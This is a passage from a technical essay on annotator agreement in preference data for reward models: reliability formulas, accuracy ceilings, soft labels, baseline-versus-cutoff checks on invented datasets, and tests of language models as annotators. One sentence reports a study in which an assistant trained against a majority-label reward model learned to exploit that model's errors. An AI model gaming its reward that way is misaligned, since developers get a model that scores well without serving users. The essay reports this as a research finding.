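reliability of the average = σ² / (σ² + (π(1 − π) − σ²)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With five annotators and r = 0.4, the result is 2 / 2.6 = 0.77. A dataset whose single labels fail the 0.667 cutoff can therefore pass it when the labels are averaged. Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both the single-label figure, for the labelling process, and the averaged figure, for the data that people use.

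Kappa can replace r when annotators are interchangeable, as when each pair goes to annotators drawn at random from a large pool. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, warn that this is often a poor assumption when the same few people judge everything. In their example, five obstetricians classify the same 20 fetal heart-rate recordings, and the share each calls abnormal ranges from 30% to 60%. For ratings on a scale, the formula can use kappa with squared weights because it is equivalent to the intraclass correlation for which the formula works.

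Unlike the reliability of an average, the reliability of a majority vote depends on more than kappa. Suppose that people split 82 to 18 on every pair in one dataset, while in another they are unanimous on 40% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. Both datasets have a kappa of 0.4, and in both the average of five labels has a reliability of 0.77. But the majority vote of five has a kappa of 0.82 in the first dataset and still only 0.4 in the second, because the majority is random on the evenly split pairs.

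Averaging also works when disagreement comes from stable differences in taste, if the developer wants to know the pool's overall preference. If 15% of people always prefer the second response, more labels will give a better estimate of that 15%. But they won't show what a particular user wants, and they won't correct a habit that the whole pool shares. The formula counts such a habit as a real difference between pairs.

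If the same five people label every pair, their average may describe those five precisely but the wider pool poorly. The same problem arises in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), which uses five AI judges from different companies. The paper treats the Spearman–Brown result as an upper bound because averaging does not remove the systematic differences between the judges.

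### Training with and without contested pairs

*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) describes an early experiment on agreement and reward models, which used summaries of Reddit posts. Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a balanced range and a random sample. They trained 13-billion-parameter reward models and tested them on 1,267 other comparisons.

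Training on the balanced set gave the highest accuracy, and training on the low-agreement set gave the lowest. For factual consistency, however, scores from the model trained on high-agreement pairs had a rank correlation of 0.75 with expert ratings, compared with 0.35 for the balanced set. For relevance, the correlations were 0.51 for the high-agreement pairs and 0.74 for the balanced set. A developer who kept only high-agreement pairs might therefore get a model that is better at detecting factual errors but worse at judging what a summary should include.

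The balanced set had an advantage because the test comparisons were a random sample and so contained a similar mixture. The poor result for low agreement is expected from the arithmetic, because a label on an evenly divided pair gives almost no information about which response people prefer.

*CharacterFlywheel* ran a more direct comparison. Three annotators judged each pair of chat responses for how engaging they were, and the researchers trained reward models on different selections of the labels. These are the results for a model that compares the two responses directly:

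| Training labels | Accuracy on one random label per pair | Accuracy on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All three labels for every pair | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random label per pair | 60.7% | 72.5% |

The choice of training labels changed accuracy by less than one point, compared with more than ten for the choice of test labels. Models that score each response separately showed a similar pattern. Removing contested pairs brought almost no benefit, although *CharacterFlywheel* cautions that tasks with factual answers may need stricter agreement.

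*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a small model's confidence to choose which pairs to keep. The small model, with 125 million parameters, labelled Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. A larger model scored 70.0% when trained on the 30% of pairs that the small model labelled most confidently, compared with 66.7% when trained on all the small model's labels and 65.7% when trained on human labels. These scores rely on a reference reward model, so they are weaker evidence about what people would prefer.

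In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found that a reward model agreed with the recorded choice on only 70–80% of pairs in four public datasets. They combined the best pairs from five datasets into a mixture 30% smaller than the best single dataset, and models trained on it did better on key benchmarks. But they also selected for well-written prompts and useful tasks, so the gain did not come only from removing disputed labels. Many of their benchmarks test mathematics, code and factual knowledge, and a model can improve on these while losing information about taste.

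The quality of this filtering depends heavily on the model that does it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) keeps some labels and reverses others. When one older reward model did this, people agreed with 69% of its decisions to keep a label and 57% of its decisions to reverse one, which is little better than chance. When two better models decided together, the rates were 86% and 92%.

### Keeping the disagreement

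Developers can also train a reward model on the share of annotators who prefer each response. If 60% prefer the first response, the training target is a soft label of 0.6 rather than 1. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses soft labels to reproduce disagreement rather than remove it as noise. It trains several reward models whose combined choices should match the observed shares.

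Testing how well a reward model predicts the share of people who prefer each response requires a measure other than accuracy. If people split 60 to 40 on a pair of responses, predictions of 0.6 and 0.99 for the majority's choice have the same accuracy, because both are above 0.5. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between predicted and observed shares, is 0 for the first prediction and 0.15 for the second.

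Soft labels don't require many annotators per pair. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) compared ten labels for each of 5,000 prompts with one label for each of 50,000, using the same total budget. With a suitable training objective, single labels lead to the right probabilities on average, because labels on similar comparisons together show how people's preferences split. Developers still need some repeated labels to check the predictions. The study's labels came from an AI model, so its results don't show how well the method works with the habits of human annotators.

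Soft labels do not always improve accuracy. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared them with majority labels on four datasets of about 8,000 to 40,000 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on 8,000 MultiPref pairs scored 71.7% on the benchmark RewardBench with soft labels and 75.9% with majority labels. Training on 20,000 HelpSteer3 pairs gave 79.4% with soft labels and 77.7% with majority labels.

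When Fang and colleagues trained an assistant against the MultiPref reward models, the assistant soon learned to exploit the majority-label model's errors. The reward models' accuracies do not show this problem, and Fang and colleagues do not report it for the soft-label model.

A soft label can only shrink the gap between two scores, so the model can't distinguish two mediocre responses from two that people love or hate. Some researchers therefore train models that predict both an average score, r, and a standard deviation, s, for each response. The probability that people prefer the first is then

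Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying every r and s by the same number leaves this unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine how large the disagreement is. In practice, the plain version of this model performed about as well as the standard one.

Fang and colleagues solved the problem by adding two labels to each response, one recording whether it exceeds a low standard of quality and the other whether it exceeds a high one. The best version scored 82.1% on RewardBench after training on MultiPref and 83.8% after training on HelpSteer3. Other AI models produced the extra labels, so some of the improvement may come from those models' judgement rather than from a better account of human disagreement.

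### Why measured accuracy has a limit

Developers usually test a reward model by checking how often it picks the response that an annotator chose. If annotators disagree, even a perfect model won't match all of their choices. A model scores highest by always picking the majority's favourite, and it can then agree with annotators more often than they agree with one another, as automated graders can.

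The agreement rate alone does not determine the limit. Let m be the majority's lead on a pair, so that a 70–30 split gives m = 0.4. On shuffled two-way choices, kappa is the average of m², and the best possible accuracy is (1 + average m) / 2. Since m lies between 0 and 1, its average lies between kappa and the square root of kappa:

| Two people agree | Kappa | Best possible accuracy on single labels |
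|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0.26 | 63–75% |
| 73% | 0.46 | 73–84% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 80–89% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 90–95% |

The lower limit applies if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest, and the upper limit applies if they split in the same proportion on every pair. With labels like InstructGPT's, a reward model with 73% accuracy might already be as accurate as possible, or it might have 11 points left to gain. Collecting more labels for each test pair would show which is the case.

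Combining several people's answers raises agreement for the same reason. Gooding and Mansoor report that annotators of the summaries agreed 72% of the time, and that taking the most common answer of three could raise this to 77%. If every comparison split people 83 to 17, two people would agree 72% of the time, and the majority of three would match a fourth person 78% of the time.

This also explains the low scores in the *CharacterFlywheel* experiment. If the trained models did no better than chance on pairs that divided the annotators, their results imply that annotators were unanimous on roughly half the pairs and had a kappa of about 0.3. A five-point improvement on unanimous pairs would then add only two or three points to accuracy on single labels. Progress is easier to see on unanimous pairs, but these are also the simplest to judge, and some are unanimous by luck, since three annotators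 choosing at random would all agree a quarter of the time.

The same reasoning applies to a model of one person's tastes, with retest agreement in place of agreement between people. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on strong preferences. If ties are ignored, the 68% retest rate for all preferences implies an accuracy limit between 68% and 80%, and the 74% rate for strong preferences implies a limit between 74% and 85%. Testing only on strong preferences can therefore raise measured accuracy without improving the model.

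The limit also depends on what information the model has about the user. In the earlier example of a pool where everyone makes a mistake 15% of the time, no model can match more than 85% of the labels. In the pool with a stable 15% minority, a model that gives every user the same scores has the same limit, but one given each user's tastes could match every label.

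## Fixed cutoffs and baselines applied to the same data

Fixed cutoffs and baselines can lead to opposite conclusions about the same labels. The three datasets below are invented. In each, crowdworkers chose between two options shown in shuffled order, and trusted annotators relabelled a random sample of the pairs.

| | Crowd kappa | Trusted kappa | Cross-kappa | Normalised cross-kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
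| Dataset 1 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 / √(0.38 × 0.42) = 0.90 |
| Dataset 2 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.15 / √(0.70 × 0.45) = 0.27 |
| Dataset 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 / √(0.05 × 0.05) = 1.00 |

Dataset 1 falls below every common agreement cutoff, even the lenient 0.4 that many medical researchers use. Two crowdworkers agree on 69% of its pairs, a crowdworker and a trusted annotator on 68%, and two trusted annotators on 71%. Replacing the crowdworkers with trusted annotators would therefore raise agreement only slightly.

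Dataset 2 passes both the 0.6 and 0.667 cutoffs. Two crowdworkers agree on 85% of its pairs, but a crowdworker and a trusted annotator agree on only 57.5%, compared with 50% by chance. The crowdworkers may share a habit, such as choosing the longer response. Even without this comparison, the gap between the two groups' own kappas is a warning. Wong and colleagues note that a crowd kappa far above the trusted annotators' kappa may indicate collusion, or guidelines so simple that they no longer capture the task.

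Dataset 3 fails every cutoff but gets a perfect score against its baseline. Any two people agree on 52.5% of its pairs, whichever group they come from. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 by averaging labels would take 76 labels per pair, compared with seven for Dataset 1.

### Reproducible noise and shared mistakes

Dataset 3 illustrates a common objection to baselines, that noisy labels can pass as long as a second group reproduces the noise. Its labels aren't pure noise, though, because labels unrelated to the responses would have a kappa of 0 and no meaningful ratio. If the true values are all 0.05, both groups lean slightly towards the same responses, and enough labels would show which ones.

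In practice, though, nobody could estimate that ratio reliably. With 500 comparisons, each kappa of 0.05 has a margin of error of about 0.09, so the true value may well be zero. Estimating the ratio to within 0.1 would take more than 100,000 comparisons. If a developer reports both kappas and their intervals beside the ratio, readers can easily see how uncertain it is.

Shared mistakes, such as both groups favoring longer responses, are a more serious problem because more data doesn't fix them. Both groups may also be working from the same bad instructions, a problem Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) describe in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. The three independently judged whether texts concerned an adversary's domestic politics, with an alpha of about 0.27. They then wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, judged the same texts again and reached 0.64. Familiarity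 with the texts may have helped them, but it can't explain why crowdworkers randomly assigned to the new instructions also agreed more. Their alpha was 0.36, compared with 0.05 for those given the original instructions, although each group had only about ten people and 20 texts.

A replication with the original instructions would have made the texts seem simply hard, whereas a cutoff would have led someone to check the instructions. Defenders of baselines can correctly answer that a replication may change the instructions instead of the annotators, and that a large rise in kappa would then reveal the fault. But someone would have to suspect the instructions before running that replication.

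### Choosing the trusted annotators

Wong and colleagues suggest linguists, medical experts, calibrated crowdworkers or the researchers themselves as trusted annotators. Their main criterion is whether the choice removes common worries about qualifications and guidelines, but that doesn't settle whose taste should count.

The choice of trusted annotators can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the trusted annotators for Dataset 2 were the developer's staff, and the developer now also collects labels from a sample of users. The users have a kappa of 0.40 among themselves and a cross-kappa of 0.50 with the crowdworkers. The normalised value is 0.50 / √(0.70 × 0.40) = 0.94, so the crowdworkers represent users well and the staff are the unusual group.

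A developer who uses a fixed cutoff also makes this choice, by using the original crowdworkers as their own standard, but doesn't have to defend it. With a baseline, the developer must name the reference group, and readers can object to it. The developer could still pick a weak group on purpose, which is one reason to publish that group's kappa too.

### How close is close enough

A developer also has to decide whether 0.90 is close enough to 1. Accepting any value above 0.8 means using a fixed cutoff again, but for a different coefficient.

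Normalised cross-kappa is arguably easier to interpret than kappa. If it is the correlation between the two groups' shares, its square is the proportion of variance they have in common, which is 81% for Dataset 1 and 7% for Dataset 2. A minimum of 0.8 would still not be the same test on every dataset. For example, the annotators described earlier choose the better response on 95% of clear pairs and 60% of close ones. If a second group does the same on clear pairs but favours the other response by 60 to 40 on every close pair, the normalised value is 0.98 when 80% of the pairs are clear and 0.67 when only 20% are.

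The developer therefore has to base the tolerance on the consequences of being wrong. Defenders of cutoffs are right that developers still need a number when they use baselines, but baselines give them better evidence for choosing it.

### What relabelling costs

The developer only needs to relabel a random sample. The table assumes two labels from each group on every sampled pair and an invented price of $5 per trusted label. The margins are approximate 95% margins for the normalised value and exclude variation from the choice of annotators.

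| Pairs relabelled | Cost of trusted labels | Dataset 1 (0.90) | Dataset 2 (0.27) | Dataset 3 (1.00) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1,000 | ±0.3 | ±0.3 | ±3 |
| 500 | $5,000 | ±0.12 to 0.15 | ±0.12 | ±1.5 |
| 2,000 | $20,000 | ±0.06 to 0.07 | ±0.06 | ±0.7 |

With 500 pairs, the developer can easily tell Dataset 1 from Dataset 2. If the original dataset has only one label per pair, the developer also needs 500 more crowd labels, which would cost $250 at 50 cents each. The total of $5,250 is about a tenth of the price of 100,000 single labels, but for a dataset of 10,000 pairs, the check would cost slightly more than the labels themselves. Experts can cost much more, about $21,000 for 1,000 trusted labels at five minutes per label and the $250 an hour that Yasunaga and colleagues paid.

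When labels are factual, an expert can mark each sampled label right or wrong, and the developer only needs to know whether the error rate is acceptable, not exactly what it is. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) recommends acceptance sampling for this, which means accepting or rejecting a batch after inspecting part of it. This can reduce the sample by up to 50% with the same statistical guarantees. Acceptance sampling doesn't suit matters of taste, because the expert has no right answer to check against.

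Few teams do even this much. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) found that only 18% of the surveyed publications with human annotation reported an error rate, and almost all of those estimates had very wide confidence intervals. Cost is a reasonable objection to large replications, but a fixed cutoff is cheaper only because it skips the comparison that would reveal the problem with Dataset 2.

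### Language models in place of annotators

Researchers already use the relative approach to decide whether a language model can replace human annotators. Nakamura and colleagues took one classification task, such as identifying negative campaigning, from each of 14 political science papers. They followed the same instructions as 13 models and 165 crowdworkers. On 20 texts per paper, mean alpha with the three human coders was 0.329 for the models and 0.199 for the crowdworkers, a difference of 0.129 (95% interval 0.033 to 0.226). The models agreed with the coders more than the crowdworkers did in 11 of the 14 papers.

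Both figures are far below 0.667, so the models and the crowdworkers would both fail a cutoff set there, which doesn't help a researcher choose between them. The comparison shows that, on these tasks, a model's label was usually a better guide to the coders' judgement than a single crowdworker's.

The low values partly reflect the sample, because half of the 20 texts were the ones on which the models disagreed most. The tasks were also hard for the coders. On the full samples of 100 texts, the coders' alpha with one another ranged from −0.02 to 0.87 and exceeded 0.667 for only three papers. For the seven papers on which the coders agreed least, their alpha averaged 0.28, and every model except the weakest had an alpha of 0.29 to 0.44 with them.

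The study does not establish whether the models were right. Its three authors, doctoral students with no practice on the tasks, served as the human coders. Limited checks against the original annotators and subject specialists found no systematic problem with the coders' labels. GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, also helped draft the instructions, which may have suited models better than crowdworkers.

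The gap may also reflect noise among the crowdworkers rather than a different standard. In the task about an adversary's domestic politics, their alpha was 0.139 with the coders but 0.047 with one another. Using the coders' alpha of 0.266 with one another from the full sample, the normalised value is 0.139 / √(0.047 × 0.266) = 1.24. Twenty texts are far too few to trust this number, but it is what one would expect if the crowdworkers were making the same judgement with more noise. If so, averaging several crowdworkers' judgements might close much of the gap. These tasks follow written rules, so the result is weak evidence that models can stand in for people on matters of taste.

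*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a study of what papers report about their annotators, found a similar result. Alpha was 0.585 between people and 0.606 for the best model. Both are below the 0.667 cutoff, but the model did at least as well as a second person.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn such comparisons into a test that a model passes or fails. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks, for each item, whether the model or the person left out agrees better with the others. If the three people choose A, A and B and the model chooses A, it beats the person who chose B and ties with the other two. Ties count for both sides. The model beats a person overall if its share of wins and ties is significantly higher than that person's share minus an allowance, ε. It passes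 if it beats at least half the people.

Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers, because replacing an expert saves more money. The choice of ε largely determines the result. In their experiments, almost every model passed with ε above 0.3 and failed with ε below 0.05. They also say that ε should reflect how serious mistakes would be. That may mean a lower ε for experts, since mistakes often matter most on the tasks that need them. None of their six models passed on the preference comparisons in MT-Bench, even with ε at 0.2, but the models included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, which are now old.

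He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, use a different test. The group's alpha must stay about the same when a model replaces each person in turn, so a model fails if it makes the group agree much more or much less. Their model passed on film ratings (p = 0.004). On political claims, the test did not establish equivalence (p = 0.155), but this does not show that the model changed the group's agreement.

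A newer test, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), accepts such a model. It draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's and recalculates alpha. The model passes if alpha falls by no more than 10% of the human disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − alpha). This limit is still a cutoff, but it was chosen by simulating annotators with known error rates, so its rate of mistakes is known, at least in the simulation. With 200 items, 98% of the models that were more accurate than the humans passed, and fewer than 5% of the less accurate ones did.

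The invented datasets show where this test can go wrong. Three labels make three pairs, and a replacement changes two of them, so for balanced labels the new alpha is roughly

(human–human alpha + 2 × model–human alpha) / 3

If a model labels Dataset 3 by coin toss, alpha falls from 0.05 to about 0.02. This drop is smaller than the allowed 0.095, so the model passes with enough data. By the same formula, a random model can pass whenever human alpha is below 0.13. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, sampling error made passing harder, and a random model passed only when human alpha was below 0.1. They therefore recommend using the test only if human alpha is at least 0.2.

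Their relative test thus needs a fixed minimum, though one based on where the test stops working. This minimum matters for preference data, where human alpha was 0.28 for MultiPref but only 0.12 for preferences about generated images, 0.04 for generated video and 0.01 for generated speech.

On Dataset 2, the problem is the baseline, because the test uses the crowdworkers as the standard. Replacing one of three crowdworkers with a trusted annotator lowers alpha from 0.70 to about (0.70 + 2 × 0.15) / 3 = 0.33. The test allows a drop of only 0.03, so the trusted annotator fails.

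A baseline can also be stricter than a cutoff. In a dataset about loneliness, human alpha was 0.90, and replacing one label with Gemini 3.7 Flash's reduced it to 0.61. The mixed group would still pass a cutoff of 0.6, but the model failed the relative test, as did every other model tested on that dataset. Across 20 datasets, 95 of 201 model-dataset combinations passed when each model used its best prompt. The best check on these results comes from a set of photographs with known correct labels, where eight of the nine model-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as a typical person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

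### Combining the rules

A developer can combine a minimum kappa with several kinds of repeated labelling. The minimum should depend on how serious an error would be, as Krippendorff recommended and *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling* (2023) suggests.

For labels with a right answer, the developer can calculate the minimum. Suppose that using a correct label gains g and using a wrong one loses l. The label is worth using if the probability that it is correct, q, is above l / (g + l). If annotators are equally accurate, make independent errors and answer an evenly balanced two-way question, kappa is (2q − 1)². When l is larger than g, this gives

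minimum kappa = ((l − g) / (l + g))²

The minimum agreement is 0.25 if a wrong label loses three times as much as a correct label gains, 0.67 if it loses ten times as much, and 0.80 if it loses 18 times as much. Krippendorff's cutoffs are therefore sensible for some factual labels and much too strict for others. Labels about taste have no right answer, so their minimum depends on the price of information instead. Dataset 3 would need about eight times as many labels as Dataset 1 to provide the same amount of information.

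A minimum of 0.25 rejects Dataset 3 and keeps the other two. But any minimum high enough to reject Dataset 2 also rejects Dataset 1, which should be kept.

Repeating the annotation with another pool of people reveals the problem with Dataset 2. That pool has to include the people whose judgments matter, because results from a broad pool can hide a failure within one group. Omar and colleagues tested models on the American chatbot safety labels, and four passed against the whole pool. Of those four, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every demographic group, while the other three failed among Latinx annotators.

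A retest can show why agreement in Dataset 3 is so low. If annotators repeat their own choices 55% of the time, they are mostly guessing. If they repeat them 90% of the time, about 79% of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people, and the labels would be almost useless for training a single reward model but valuable for training personalised ones. A retest wouldn't reveal the problem with Dataset 2, because its annotators agree with one another 85% of the time and so must repeat their own choices at least that often.

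Requiring a high kappa for questions of fact, and judging questions of taste by a separate standard without that requirement, could reveal a fault in Dataset 1. Suppose the developer also asks whether each response contains an error, and kappa is 0.45 among the crowdworkers but 0.85 among the trusted annotators. The crowdworkers are then missing errors, even though their overall preferences resemble the trusted annotators'.

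Calderon and colleagues give an example of how testing each criterion separately helps show where a model succeeds. In a set of rated summaries, people gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. A small Mistral model also gave mostly top scores for consistency and passed only on that criterion. Its ratings across all four criteria had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. The developer would still need to check the few inconsistent summaries.

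| Check | What it detects | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum kappa of 0.25 | Too little information per label | Passes | Passes | Caught |
| Retest | Guessing and careless answers | Passes if people are consistent | Passes | Caught if people are guessing |
| Replication in another pool | Judgements that don't carry over | Passes | Caught | Too imprecise to judge |
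| Separate factual question | Errors that annotators miss | Caught if they miss errors | Caught if their habit hides errors | Depends on the answers |

None of these checks reliably detects a bias that every group shares. To find one, the developer has to test for specific biases, for instance with pairs in which the longer response is clearly worse.

Each extra check also gives good labels another chance to fail. If four independent checks each wrongly reject good data 5% of the time, 19% of good datasets will fail at least one. A team should therefore investigate a failure before discarding the labels.
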